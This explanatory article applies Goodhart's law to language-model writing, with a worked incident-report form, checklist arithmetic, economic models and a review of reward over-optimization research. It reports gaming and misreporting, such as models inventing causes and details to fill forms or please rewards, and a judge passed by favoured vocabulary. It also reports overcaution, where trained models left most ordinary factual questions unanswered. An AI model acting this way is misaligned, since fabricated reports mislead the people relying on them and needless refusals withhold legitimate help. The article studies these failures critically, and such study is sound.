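# Goodhart's law in language-model writing: length limits, required fields and checklists

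## What a proxy is, and how a form or a limit becomes one

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once people use it as a goal. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who saw the effect in monetary statistics in the early 1970s, and people have since applied it to school tests, police records and machine learning. It also applies to text written by large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A person who asks a model for text often adds rules that are easy to check, such as a maximum length or a form that allows no empty fields. Accuracy and usefulness are much harder to check, so a model can follow every rule and still produce a poor text.

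For example, a company might ask a model to write an incident report, the short document that engineers write after a system breaks. The model gets the log of an online service and a form with four fields to fill in. The log shows that the service failed at 14:02 and recovered after a restart at 14:31. Nobody found the cause of the failure.

| Field | Rule | What the rule stands in for | What the log supports |
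|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | at most 280 characters | a busy reader can take it in at once | two times, a restart, no known cause |
| Root cause | "hardware", "software" or "human error" | somebody worked out why it happened | none of the three |
| Lessons | at least three | the team learned something | one at most: the cause is still open |
| Fix verified | yes or no | the fault will not come back | no fix on record |

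A model can easily fill in this form even though the log shows no cause. It enters "software", since most outages of this kind are software faults. It adds three lessons that would suit any outage (improve monitoring, document the restart procedure, review the alerts) and ticks "yes" because the service did come back, so every field passes. A manager who tallies root causes over a hundred such forms will see a software problem that nobody observed. The length limit does no damage here, since "The service failed at 14:02 and recovered after a restart at 14:31. The log shows no cause." takes 91 characters.

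The *target* is what the company wants from the text, an accurate account that helps somebody prevent the next failure. A *proxy* is something easier to check that stands in for the target, such as a filled field or a character count. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models exploit the scores that developers train them on, uses *r\**(*x*, *y*) for the true objective, which nobody can observe directly, and *r̃*(*x*, *y*) for the proxy, where *x* is a prompt and *y* is an output. It calls the difference *r\** − *r̃* the proxy gap. By the survey's definition, the trouble begins as soon as the proxy ranks two outputs in a different order from the true objective. The incident form already does this, because it accepts a report with an invented cause and rejects one that leaves the field empty and explains why.

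The form is still a reasonable idea. In most incidents somebody finds the cause, and in those cases a filled-in field is a fair sign that the investigation is finished.

### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

Goodhart's career memoir, *Whither Now?* (1997), describes how the law came about. In 1970 the Bank of England published a study, partly Goodhart's work, which found a stable statistical relation between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for dropping its direct controls on lending, because a stable relation meant that it could control money growth through interest rates alone. After the change in 1971, banks competed hard for deposits by paying much higher interest on them. Broad money grew far faster than the relation implied, and the relation broke down within a couple of years of being estimated. Similar relations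 became unreliable in most developed countries around the same time. Goodhart noticed that the relation almost always failed worst for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

Goodhart turned this observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote" in 1975, at a conference in Australia. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original wording, that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

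The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. It is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article *'Improving ratings'*, about the spread of audit in British universities. Strathern drew on Keith Hoskin, who had published a similar sentence the year before. The word "target" can mislead, because Strathern uses it for a number that people must hit, which is the proxy used as a goal, and not for what anybody ultimately wants.

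The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached much the same conclusion independently, and Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, says Campbell did so first. Campbell (2011), a reprint of a 1976 essay, states two laws together. The more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more it comes under "corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell says his examples are mostly anecdotal, but one of them fits the incident form closely. Some American police departments came under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes they had solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, which the department could then record as solved. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were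 false.

The root-cause field is an almost pure case of the collapse Goodhart described. When the field is optional, an entry means that somebody probably found a cause. Once the field is required, every report has an entry whether or not anybody found a cause, so having an entry no longer correlates with a finished investigation.

### Constraints, objectives and checklists

Rules for a text differ in how they affect the writer. A *constraint* is either met or broken. The strictest kind is a hard limit, such as the 280-character ceiling. Texts of 91 and 279 characters satisfy it equally, and a text of 281 fails as completely as one of 2,000. Once a text is within the limit, the rule has no further effect.

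An *objective* is a quantity of which more is better, such as a quality score from a reader. There is an incentive to raise it however high it already is.

A *checklist* is a set of constraints with a count on top. Write *c*ᵢ(*y*) = 1 if the text *y* meets item *i*, and 0 if it does not. The checklist score is then

*S*(*y*) = *w*₁*c*₁(*y*) + *w*₂*c*₂(*y*) + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ(*y*),

where the weights *w* are all 1 in a plain count. Each item is a yes-or-no matter, but the sum is something to raise, so a checklist behaves as an objective as soon as anybody ranks or rewards texts by it. Score the incident report this way. An honest version has a short summary (pass), no root cause (fail), one lesson (fail) and "no" under "fix verified" (pass), which makes two out of four. The invented version scores four. Nothing in the sum records that the two extra points came from made-up content, and anything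 the list leaves out has no weight at all, an omission whose consequences economists have worked out formally.

A constraint can do harm under even slight pressure if no true text satisfies it. The usual picture of Goodhart's law, in which a little pressure helps and too much hurts, suits objectives better. Plenty of true summaries fit into 280 characters, but no true entry fits into the root-cause field, so any writer who obeys the form has to write something unsupported. Whether each rule allows an honest answer therefore matters more than how many rules the form has. An *escape value*, a permitted entry such as "insufficient evidence", allows one.

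### How a language model learns to write

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. If the last sentence exceeds a length limit, the model cannot trim the first one without drafting the whole passage again.

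Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, but that alone does not produce an assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2025) gives a model with only this initial training the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, faith-based organizations and plant breeders' rights. A model with the later training answers in two sentences and stops.

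The first of those later stages is *instruction tuning*, in which the developers show the model many requests with good answers and it learns to predict such answers, still token by token. In the next stage, learning from human preferences, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people prefer. The developers then apply *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model being trained this way the *policy*. A penalty usually limits how far it drifts from its starting point. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train directly on the preferred and rejected answers.

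For mathematics and code, the reward can come from a program that checks the final answer or runs tests, rather than from people's preferences. For open-ended text, it often comes from another language model, which developers prompt to score an answer or choose the better of two.

All of these rewards are proxies, and Lambert describes the reward signal as "at best a proxy objective". Wang, Tian and colleagues trace where each one loses information. A reward model reduces many people's varied preferences to a single number, so an authoritative tone can score well because people tended to approve of it. An AI judge adds its own blind spots. A program that checks the final answer gives the same reward to sound reasoning and to a lucky guess preceded by invented steps. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes measuring the drift in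 judges by counting how often a judge passes work that failed.

A judge's small habits can matter a good deal once they become training data. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) describes an attempt to make a model's written style less artificial. The judge chose the shorter answer in 68% of the pairs where its verdicts agreed, though nobody had asked for short answers. One model trained on such pairs was rejected because its median answer fell to 75 characters. A later version kept the style with a median of 213 characters.

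When software has to read a model's answer, developers usually ask for JSON, a plain-text format of named fields and values, and describe the permitted answers in a *JSON schema*. The schema for the incident report would require all four fields, cap the summary at 280 characters, list the three allowed causes, set a minimum of three lessons and accept only true or false for the last field. Some systems enforce the schema while the model writes by blocking any token that would break it. A model in such a system cannot enter "unknown" under root cause, however high a probability it assigns to that word.

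### Four ways a proxy comes apart from its target

Manheim and Garrabrant say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. They sort the causes into four kinds. In their basic model, someone has a goal *G* but can see only a metric *M*, and accepts every state of the world where *M* reaches some threshold. An editor does this by accepting any text with a high enough score.

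*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a judge's score *M* is a summary's true quality *G* plus noise, and we pick the highest-scoring of a hundred summaries. The winner is probably good, but noise probably raised its score too. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a summary that scores four points above average is, on average, only two points better in quality. Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect occurs with every inexact metric. It is also the mildest of the four types, since the top-scoring summary is still the best bet. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, calls it the easiest to beat, because one can discount the score by the expected noise.

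*Extremal* Goodhart appears when optimization pushes the proxy into a range where the old relation no longer holds. Among ordinary short stories, the longer ones may well be better because they have room for a plot, but this is little evidence that a 2,500-word story is good when a model has stretched it to raise its score. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists penalties for faults that appeared under a preference reward in creative writing. Several of them describe this failure in stories that run far past a natural ending, with repeated epilogues that each restate the theme. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failure is harder to predict because the relation appears to hold in every case anyone has checked.

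*Causal* Goodhart happens when somebody sets the proxy directly and the target does not change with it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates this with answer length. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and optimizing for the score then produces longer answers with no more information in them. The lessons field works the same way. A company's old reports that list three lessons probably came from thorough investigations, but requiring three lessons from a writer who has only a three-line log produces three lessons with no investigation behind them.

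*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. A familiar written example is a job applicant who copies phrases from an advertisement into a CV because a program screens for them. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the kind closest to Campbell's law. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set adversarial Goodhart aside because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose. That reason is dated, since the survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues now has separate classes for judge manipulation and test tampering.

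*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an earlier version of the scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that "regressional" does not sound like anything in the original law. The second objection is historically right. Goodhart's money relation failed because banks changed their behaviour, and noise had little to do with it. The regressional category is still worth keeping for written text, because it covers the common situation where nobody games the measure and the best-scoring text still disappoints.

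El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, where pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between measure and goal, and that long tails make harm more likely. An incident report can contain both minor and serious discrepancies. Three bland lessons waste a minute of the reader's time, while "hardware" falsely given as the cause can send a team to replace machines that work.

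### Pressure in training and pressure at writing time

A proxy can affect a model's text during training, when a reward makes lasting changes to the model, or at writing time, when the model is fixed and the rule is given in a prompt or a schema.

Training can optimize a proxy very hard. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a training run on legal questions in which the proxy reward increased with citations, legal vocabulary and length. Answers grew until they clustered at the maximum length the setup allowed. Over the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03.

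That proxy was deliberately crude. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a setup closer to ordinary practice. They trained small models (between one and two billion parameters) against learned reward models, and used the average of two larger reward models as the measure of true quality. Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in true quality. True quality levelled off but did not collapse, which is the weak form of Goodhart's law. Because the quality measure also came from reward models, it is an imperfect measure of true quality, though separate judge models agreed with it on about 86% of the pairs in a calibration set.

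They also tested selection and training separately. In one arm, they drew up to 256 answers per prompt from a fixed model and kept the one the proxy scored highest. In the other, they trained the model by reinforcement learning. In the pairing that showed the effect most strongly, formatting such as headings and bullets contributed none of the unbacked reward early in training but 35% by the end, as the model learned to produce the formatting the proxy rewarded. Selecting among the fixed model's answers showed no such effect.

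The effect of training depended on the reward model. Wang, Du and colleagues asked two models about some 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist. Before reinforcement learning, the models invented details in 83% and 95% of cases. The team then trained both models separately against two reward models, neither of which checked facts. One gave higher scores to confident, specific answers, and training against it raised the rates to 97% and 100%. The other gave higher scores to answers that explained how to look things up. Training against it cut the rates to 17% and 30%, but the models also left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered.

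While a model is writing, its parameters don't change and there is no reward to raise. An instruction that the root cause must be "hardware", "software" or "human error" changes the text only because earlier training taught the model to follow instructions. That training also leaves other habits. Wang, Du and colleagues found that heavy formatting became more common in all three publicly released series of models they studied at the stage where developers train on preferences. So a model already leans toward a certain kind of finished answer before anyone gives it a form.

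Whether a false entry comes from the form or from training matters in practice, because only the developer can change what training rewarded, while anybody can add "unknown" to a form's list of causes. Adding it is also an easy way to test where the problem comes from. If the model switches to "unknown", the form was forcing the false entry. If it still writes "software", the habit more likely comes from training, and a better form won't be enough to remove it.

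## Why meeting every checked item can lower the quality of the whole

The root-cause field in the incident form did damage because no honest entry fitted it. A checklist can also make a text worse when every item on it is sensible and has an honest answer, because the items compete for the same room. The argument has four premises:

1. The checks cover only part of what the reader wants. A tick records that the text deals with an item, but not how well.
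2. Effort or space is limited, so more on one item means less on another.
3. A token treatment of an item earns the same tick as a full one and costs less.
4. Somebody rewards, selects or instructs the writer to earn ticks.

If all four conditions hold, the way to meet the most checklist items is to give each one little effort, and the resulting text can be worth less than one that covers half the items properly.

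### Five items and ten units of effort

Suppose the engineers now know why their service failed, and the company wants a one-page report of at most 300 words on five items: the timeline, the cause, the effect on customers, the fix, and the steps that will prevent a repeat. A full treatment of an item takes 90 words and has a value of 3 to the reader. A token treatment, which mentions the item without telling the reader much, takes 45 words and has a value of 0.5. Either treatment earns a tick on the checklist. An item left out earns no tick and has a value of 0.

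| Report | Effort used | Ticks | Value to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| three full treatments | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| two full, two token | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| one full, four token | 9 | 5 | 5 |

The ranking by ticks is the reverse of the ranking by value. Each step down the table replaces one full treatment with two token ones. This takes no extra effort and adds a tick, but loses two points of value. Per unit of effort, a token treatment earns twice as many ticks as a full one, but only a third of the value.

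The table also understates how much a checklist can lower quality. Five token treatments take 7.5 units and earn the same five ticks, but are worth only 2.5. A writer who cares only about ticks has no reason to prefer the report worth 5.

A language model doesn't get tired, so "effort" has to mean something else here. The plainest case is a word limit, where words used on one point are not available for another. In training, effort means how hard it is for the model to find an answer. Training can only reinforce answers that the model actually produces, and the model produces a passable mention of a point far more often than a good account of it. Wang, Tian and colleagues make the related argument in their survey that when an evaluator gives two outputs the same score, optimization pushes the model toward whichever takes less computation.

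### When the conclusion fails

The reversal depends on the numbers, and it disappears if any premise is false enough.

A complete check would score each point by its actual value to the reader (3, 0.5 or 0), so the best report would score highest. Checklists that only count mentions are far from this. They also tend to reward including material much more than leaving it out, an imbalance researchers have measured in rubrics.

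With 15 units, the writer can treat all five points fully, and the best report also gets the top score. The conflict is already gone at 13.5 units, where four full treatments and one token treatment make a better report than any with fewer ticks. A writer who wants to serve the reader then loses no ticks by doing so, but a large budget doesn't guarantee a good report, because five token treatments still score full marks.

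Suppose the writer wants to help the reader but also values each tick at *b* points. The three reports in the table are then worth 9 + 3*b*, 7 + 4*b* and 5 + 5*b* to the writer. The writer chooses three full treatments when *b* is below 2 and goes straight to five ticks when it is above 2. The checklist therefore looks harmless until a small increase in *b* past 2 cuts the report's value to the reader from 9 to 5. The change would be more gradual if each extra tick reduced that value by more than the last one did.

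Some checklist items are hard to meet without doing the work, such as "States the time of failure as recorded in the log", which requires reading the log. If a token treatment earns no tick, a writer with 10 units can get at most three ticks, and the report with three ticks is also the most valuable.

Replacing one full treatment with two token ones lowers quality only if the two together are worth less than the full one, which here means less than 1.5 each. In a safety notice, one sentence on each hazard may well be worth more than a thorough paragraph on half of them. In that case, a checklist is a good idea even under heavy pressure.

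This pressure can arise without training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which a revised prompt, without any retraining, raised the share of explanations that a judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's favoured vocabulary, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before, which makes this a nearly pure case of token treatment.

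### Paying for the part of a job that one can measure

Economists worked out a version of this argument for wages. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and to drill the basic skills on the test. (One South Carolina teacher had already gone further in 1989 and passed the answers to her geography classes.)

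In the simplest version of the model, a worker divides effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that the employer can't. The wage is a fixed sum plus α times the measured result. The best α has the same sign as

*B*₁ − *B*₂ · *C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂.

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, respectively. *C*₂₂ is how quickly further effort on the unmeasured task becomes harder for the worker, and *C*₁₂ is how much harder further effort on one task becomes as the worker puts more effort into the other. In the full formula, α is also smaller when the measurement is noisy and the worker dislikes risk.

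If *C*₁₂ is negative, the tasks are complements, and the employer has more reason to pay for the measured one than if it were the only task. Some checklist items work like this. A writer who has to give exact times must read the log, and will then probably write a better account of the cause. If *C*₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes, and the employer should pay less for the measured result because the payment draws effort away from the other task. The best α can even be negative, although the employer wants the measured work done.

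Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a contractor renovating a house. The client can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the contractor cares only about total effort, not how it is divided between the measured and unmeasured parts of the job, and that the job is worthless if the unmeasured part gets no attention. They also assume that the contractor will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and is willing to divide it as the client asks. Under these assumptions, the best linear contract has no bonus for punctuality, because even a small one would draw all of the contractor's effort to finishing on time.

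Much of this argument depends on the assumption that people do some good work without a bonus, which is also the assumption that matters most for language models. A model earns no wage, but the equivalent of a fixed wage is to ask for a good report and mention the five points without scoring the result by how many it covers. This works to the extent that earlier training has made the model inclined to write good reports. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why a publication might pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a salary.

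They also find that an employer who can split the work should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with strong incentives only in the first. A model could split an incident report the same way, extracting times and system names in one step under strict checks, then writing the explanation in a separate step that isn't scored by how many checklist items it meets.

### Objectives that leave something out

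In that model, the house can at worst end up worthless. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask how much worse things can get when a machine keeps optimizing an incomplete objective. In their model, the state of the world has *L* attributes, and a person is better off with more of any of them. The machine's objective includes only *J* of these, with *J* smaller than *L*. All the attributes draw on limited resources, and each has a minimum value.

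If the optimization settles, every attribute omitted from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. The proof is that as long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the machine can raise its score by lowering that attribute a little and using the freed resources to improve one that is included in the objective.

An omitted attribute falling to its minimum need not be a disaster, because that minimum might be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that every incomplete objective of this kind can lead to an arbitrarily large loss for the person if and only if two conditions hold: going too far in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state, and an omitted attribute can fall low enough. The first condition typically holds when extra amounts of an attribute become less valuable or require giving up more and more of the others.

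Their example is a system that recommends content, with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. Suppose the designers specify only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero. The system then raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero, for a total of 14.1.

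In written text too, the danger of leaving an attribute off a checklist depends on how bad that attribute can get. Omitting accuracy is therefore more dangerous than omitting depth. The worst a report can do with a neglected point is leave it out, so thin coverage wastes the reader's time but does limited harm. A false statement about the cause of a failure can be worse than no statement, and the harm depends on what the reader does next.

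Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two ways to avoid this problem. The first is to require the machine to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that a suitably chosen proxy rises only when true utility does. An editor does something similar by telling a model to rewrite the summary and leave the rest of the report alone. The second is to keep changing the objective. At each stage, the person picks the attributes that currently bring the most utility for the resources they use, and the machine improves those for a short while. This is guaranteed to help only if the machine doesn't waste resources. Without that assumption, the safest policy in their model is to switch the machine off immediately.

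Updates to the objective can also come too slowly. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) repeatedly updated a proxy that learned only from an expert model's numerical scores. In every round, training began to over-optimize the proxy within 200 steps. A proxy that learned from the expert's full written feedback was more robust, which suggests that the content of the updates matters as well as their frequency.

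### When a proxy is hackable

The table of three reports fits a formal definition from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Write *J*₁(π) for the average true reward of a policy π and *J*₂(π) for its average proxy reward. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

A proxy is hackable if it scores one policy above another and the true reward ranks them the other way. For example, the proxy scores always writing the five-tick report above always writing the three-tick report, while the true reward is higher for the three-tick report. A tie doesn't count, so a proxy that gives two policies the same score isn't hackable for that reason alone, even if their true rewards differ.

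Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. A reward for the attic and the bedroom alone is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because a clean attic scores higher under it than a clean bedroom and kitchen together. As a rule of thumb, a reward can safely leave out details if together they matter less than any single thing it includes. Few writing checklists would meet this condition, since accuracy, relevance and clarity together usually matter more than any one required point.

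The result is much stricter for policies that involve chance. If neither the proxy nor the true reward is constant, the proxy is unhackable across the set of all such policies only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. A proxy can rank individual texts correctly and still fail this condition. Suppose texts X, Y and Z have true values 9, 7 and 0 and proxy scores 3, 2 and 0, so both measures put them in the same order. A policy that writes X 70% of the time and Z the rest has an average proxy score of 2.1 and an average true value of 6.3. Always writing Y gives 2 and 7, so the mixed policy gets the higher proxy score even though the reader would be better off with Y. This case is relevant to language models because they normally choose their words with some randomness. For a finite list of policies, Skalse and colleagues show that useful unhackable proxies always exist,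 apart from trivial cases.

The paper acknowledges that its definition is very demanding. A pair of reward functions counts as hackable even if they disagree only about some excellent but low-scoring behaviour that no training run would ever find. The paper also stresses that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee that imperfect proxies are safe, but it doesn't show how often or how badly they fail.

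*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues that is closer to what a person using a checklist would want to know. Given a reference policy and a proxy that correlates with true reward under that policy, the proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it gets less true reward than the reference policy. By this standard, the same checklist can be harmful or helpful depending on who is writing. If a writer normally covers three points fully, trying to tick every item lowers the value of the work from 9 to 5 or less. If a careless writer normally covers one point and stops, it might raise the value from 3 to 5.

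### The rise and fall of true quality

These definitions compare policies but don't show what happens on the way from one to another. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured this in 2022, in an experiment that later work still uses as its starting point. Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 comparisons between answers with this model and used most of them to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized answers against each proxy and recorded the gold score.

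They measured how far optimization had moved the model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and took its square root, *d*. For best-of-*n* selection, which draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gain in gold score followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

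*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*).

The constants α and β are fitted to the data. This α is unrelated to the one in the wage formula. In the best-of-*n* formula, true quality rises until *d* = α/(2β), then falls, and at twice that distance the gain is zero. The researchers chose this formula after looking at selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't hold right at the start, where its slope would be infinite.

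The researchers attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, which is called extremal Goodhart. Noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall, because with well-behaved random error a higher score would still mean a better answer on average. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. A larger policy did not over-optimize more, and models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at nearly the same KL divergence. Penalizing movement away from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping early, though this result may depend on the training settings.

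The main limitation is that the gold model isn't a person. If it gives a high score to something people would dislike, the experiment counts that as a real improvement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* acknowledges this limitation. The measured gap therefore covers only part of the difference between a reward and what a reader wants.

The curve has held up well in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, with GPT-4's verdicts standing in for true quality. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-*n* experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, and asked how far one can safely push a proxy trained on *M* comparisons. In their theory, the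 achievable gain grows in proportion to

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *K* is the permitted KL divergence. Pushing much beyond log *M* brings no further guaranteed gain and risks over-optimization. The logarithm makes data a slow remedy. On the bare formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the best achievable gain by only about 40%.

The measurements clearly rule out growth proportional to *M* or √*M*. For the smallest proxy, they barely distinguish √log *M* from log *M*, because the two formulas explain 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy, so the safe limit for actual training is still untested.

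*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which selecting harder on an imperfect proxy must eventually reduce true quality. Wahi lists four patterns from that work: true quality can improve steadily, rise and then fall, decline immediately, or decline and then recover. A proxy that always exceeds the true score by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks all the answers correctly.

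In the legal training run in *Better Call Reward*, accuracy seems to have fallen from the start, without an early period of improvement. After 15 of the 476 steps, the model answered half of 84 test questions correctly. After 45 steps it answered a third correctly, although the KL divergence was still below 0.01. These early figures are rough because there were so few questions, but the final result is clear. On a larger set of 320 questions, training turned 141 right answers into wrong ones and corrected only 4.

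### Is the distortion inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make the strongest claim of this kind. They argue that any optimized AI system will neglect the qualities that its evaluation doesn't cover, whatever the training method, and that this is a structural fact and not a bug that somebody could fix. Their model adapts Holmstrom and Milgrom's. Output has *N* qualities with true weights *w*ᵢ, the evaluation has only *K* dimensions, with *K* smaller than *N*, and the agent divides a fixed amount of effort among the qualities. The agent acts as if quality *i* had the weight

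*v*ᵢ = λ*r*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ if the evaluation scores it, and

*v*ᵢ = (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ if it doesn't.

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for quality *i*, and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation, rather than the true objective, drives the agent's behaviour. Unscored qualities lose weight relative to scored ones, so the agent shifts effort away from them and the result is worse than the ideal.

This follows from the formula for the weights, but Wang and Huang present it as a consequence of axioms that no alignment researcher could deny, and those axioms don't imply it. One axiom is that the evaluation has fewer dimensions than the output has qualities. A single score equal to the reader's true overall judgment satisfies that axiom and distorts nothing. Wang and Huang reply to a similar objection that a single score lets the agent improve in only one direction. That is true, but it is the right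 direction if the score matches the true objective. The distortion comes from the further assumption that some qualities receive no reward at all. This is a realistic assumption about how people build most checklists, but it doesn't hold for every finite evaluation.

The model also rules out any benefit from evaluation. It fixes total effort and assumes that an agent that ignores the evaluation (λ = 0) already divides its effort perfectly, so adding a reward can only make that division worse. Real language models start far from ideal, and preference training turns one that rambles off topic into one that answers the question. The theoretical model leaves out the part of the over-optimization curve where quality rises, so it can't be used to work out when to stop optimizing.

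Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows without limit as AI systems get more tools. The number of qualities grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, because pairs of tools interact. Evaluation grows more slowly, so the share of qualities it covers falls toward zero. They assume that less coverage always means more distortion, and conclude that distortion must eventually exceed that of any system with a given level of coverage. They never prove this assumption, and it is false in their own model. When no qualities are scored, every weight shrinks by the same factor, so the agent divides its effort ideally.

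Suppose an output has four equally important qualities, each growing with the square root of the effort spent on it, with λ set to one half and every reward equal to the true weight. The loss compared with the ideal is zero with no scored qualities, 5.5% with one, 5.1% with two, 2.9% with three and zero again with four. If the output has a hundred qualities and the evaluation still scores only one, the loss drops to about 0.5%, even though coverage has fallen from a quarter to a hundredth. The loss would grow only if the reward for the scored quality were much larger or something else in the model changed.

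The useful part of the paper, which is narrower than its title suggests, is the ratio *v*ᵢ/*w*ᵢ. For qualities that are equally easy to improve, this ratio predicts which ones a model will overdo and which it will neglect. A developer could estimate it before releasing the model, partly by comparing how the model behaves with and without the evaluation. Wang and Huang also propose giving the same model more tools and measuring whether the unscored qualities decline, but they report no experiments.

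*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) already cites the paper as proof that hacking is "a structural equilibrium rather than a correctable bug". In the multimodal study's tests, larger models and better rewards both reduced hacking, but the best combination, a 32-billion-parameter model with an improved reward, still showed it in 11.9% of cases. This is good evidence that neither remedy was sufficient in those tests, but it doesn't show whether an even better reward would bring the figure close to zero.

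## Length limits in the prompt: ceilings, floors and exact counts

A length limit is one of the easiest rules to check, because a program can count characters without interpreting the text. The limit can be a ceiling, a floor or an exact count.

A ceiling, such as "at most 280 characters", encourages a writer to drop qualifications, since a sentence usually reads just as well without its "may" or "as far as we know". A floor, such as "at least 1,000 words", encourages padding. An exact count encourages either fault, depending on whether the first draft is too long or too short.

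### The incident summary in 280 characters

The incident form limits the summary to 280 characters. The log records two times and a restart, and nobody knows the cause. A careful engineer would add that nobody can tell whether the restart fixed the fault. The table shows a draft with all of these qualifications and two versions that fit the limit.

| Version | Text | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The service failed at 14:02 and recovered after a restart at 14:31. The restart may have fixed the fault, or the fault may have cleared by itself; the log does not show which. The log gives no cause for the failure, and nobody has found one since, so the same failure could happen again. | 287 |
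| Honest | The service failed at 14:02 and recovered after a restart at 14:31. Nobody has found the cause, and the log does not show whether the restart fixed the fault, so the failure could happen again. | 193 |
| Over-claiming | The service failed at 14:02 and recovered after a restart at 14:31. The restart fixed the fault. | 96 |

The draft is seven characters too long. The honest version keeps the draft's uncertainty and saves space by not saying that the fault may have cleared by itself, which a reader can infer. The over-claiming version takes less thought to write. Deleting "may have" from the draft turns a guess into a finding, and deleting everything after "fault" removes the warning. All the times are still right, so a manager who checked this version against the log might well approve it.

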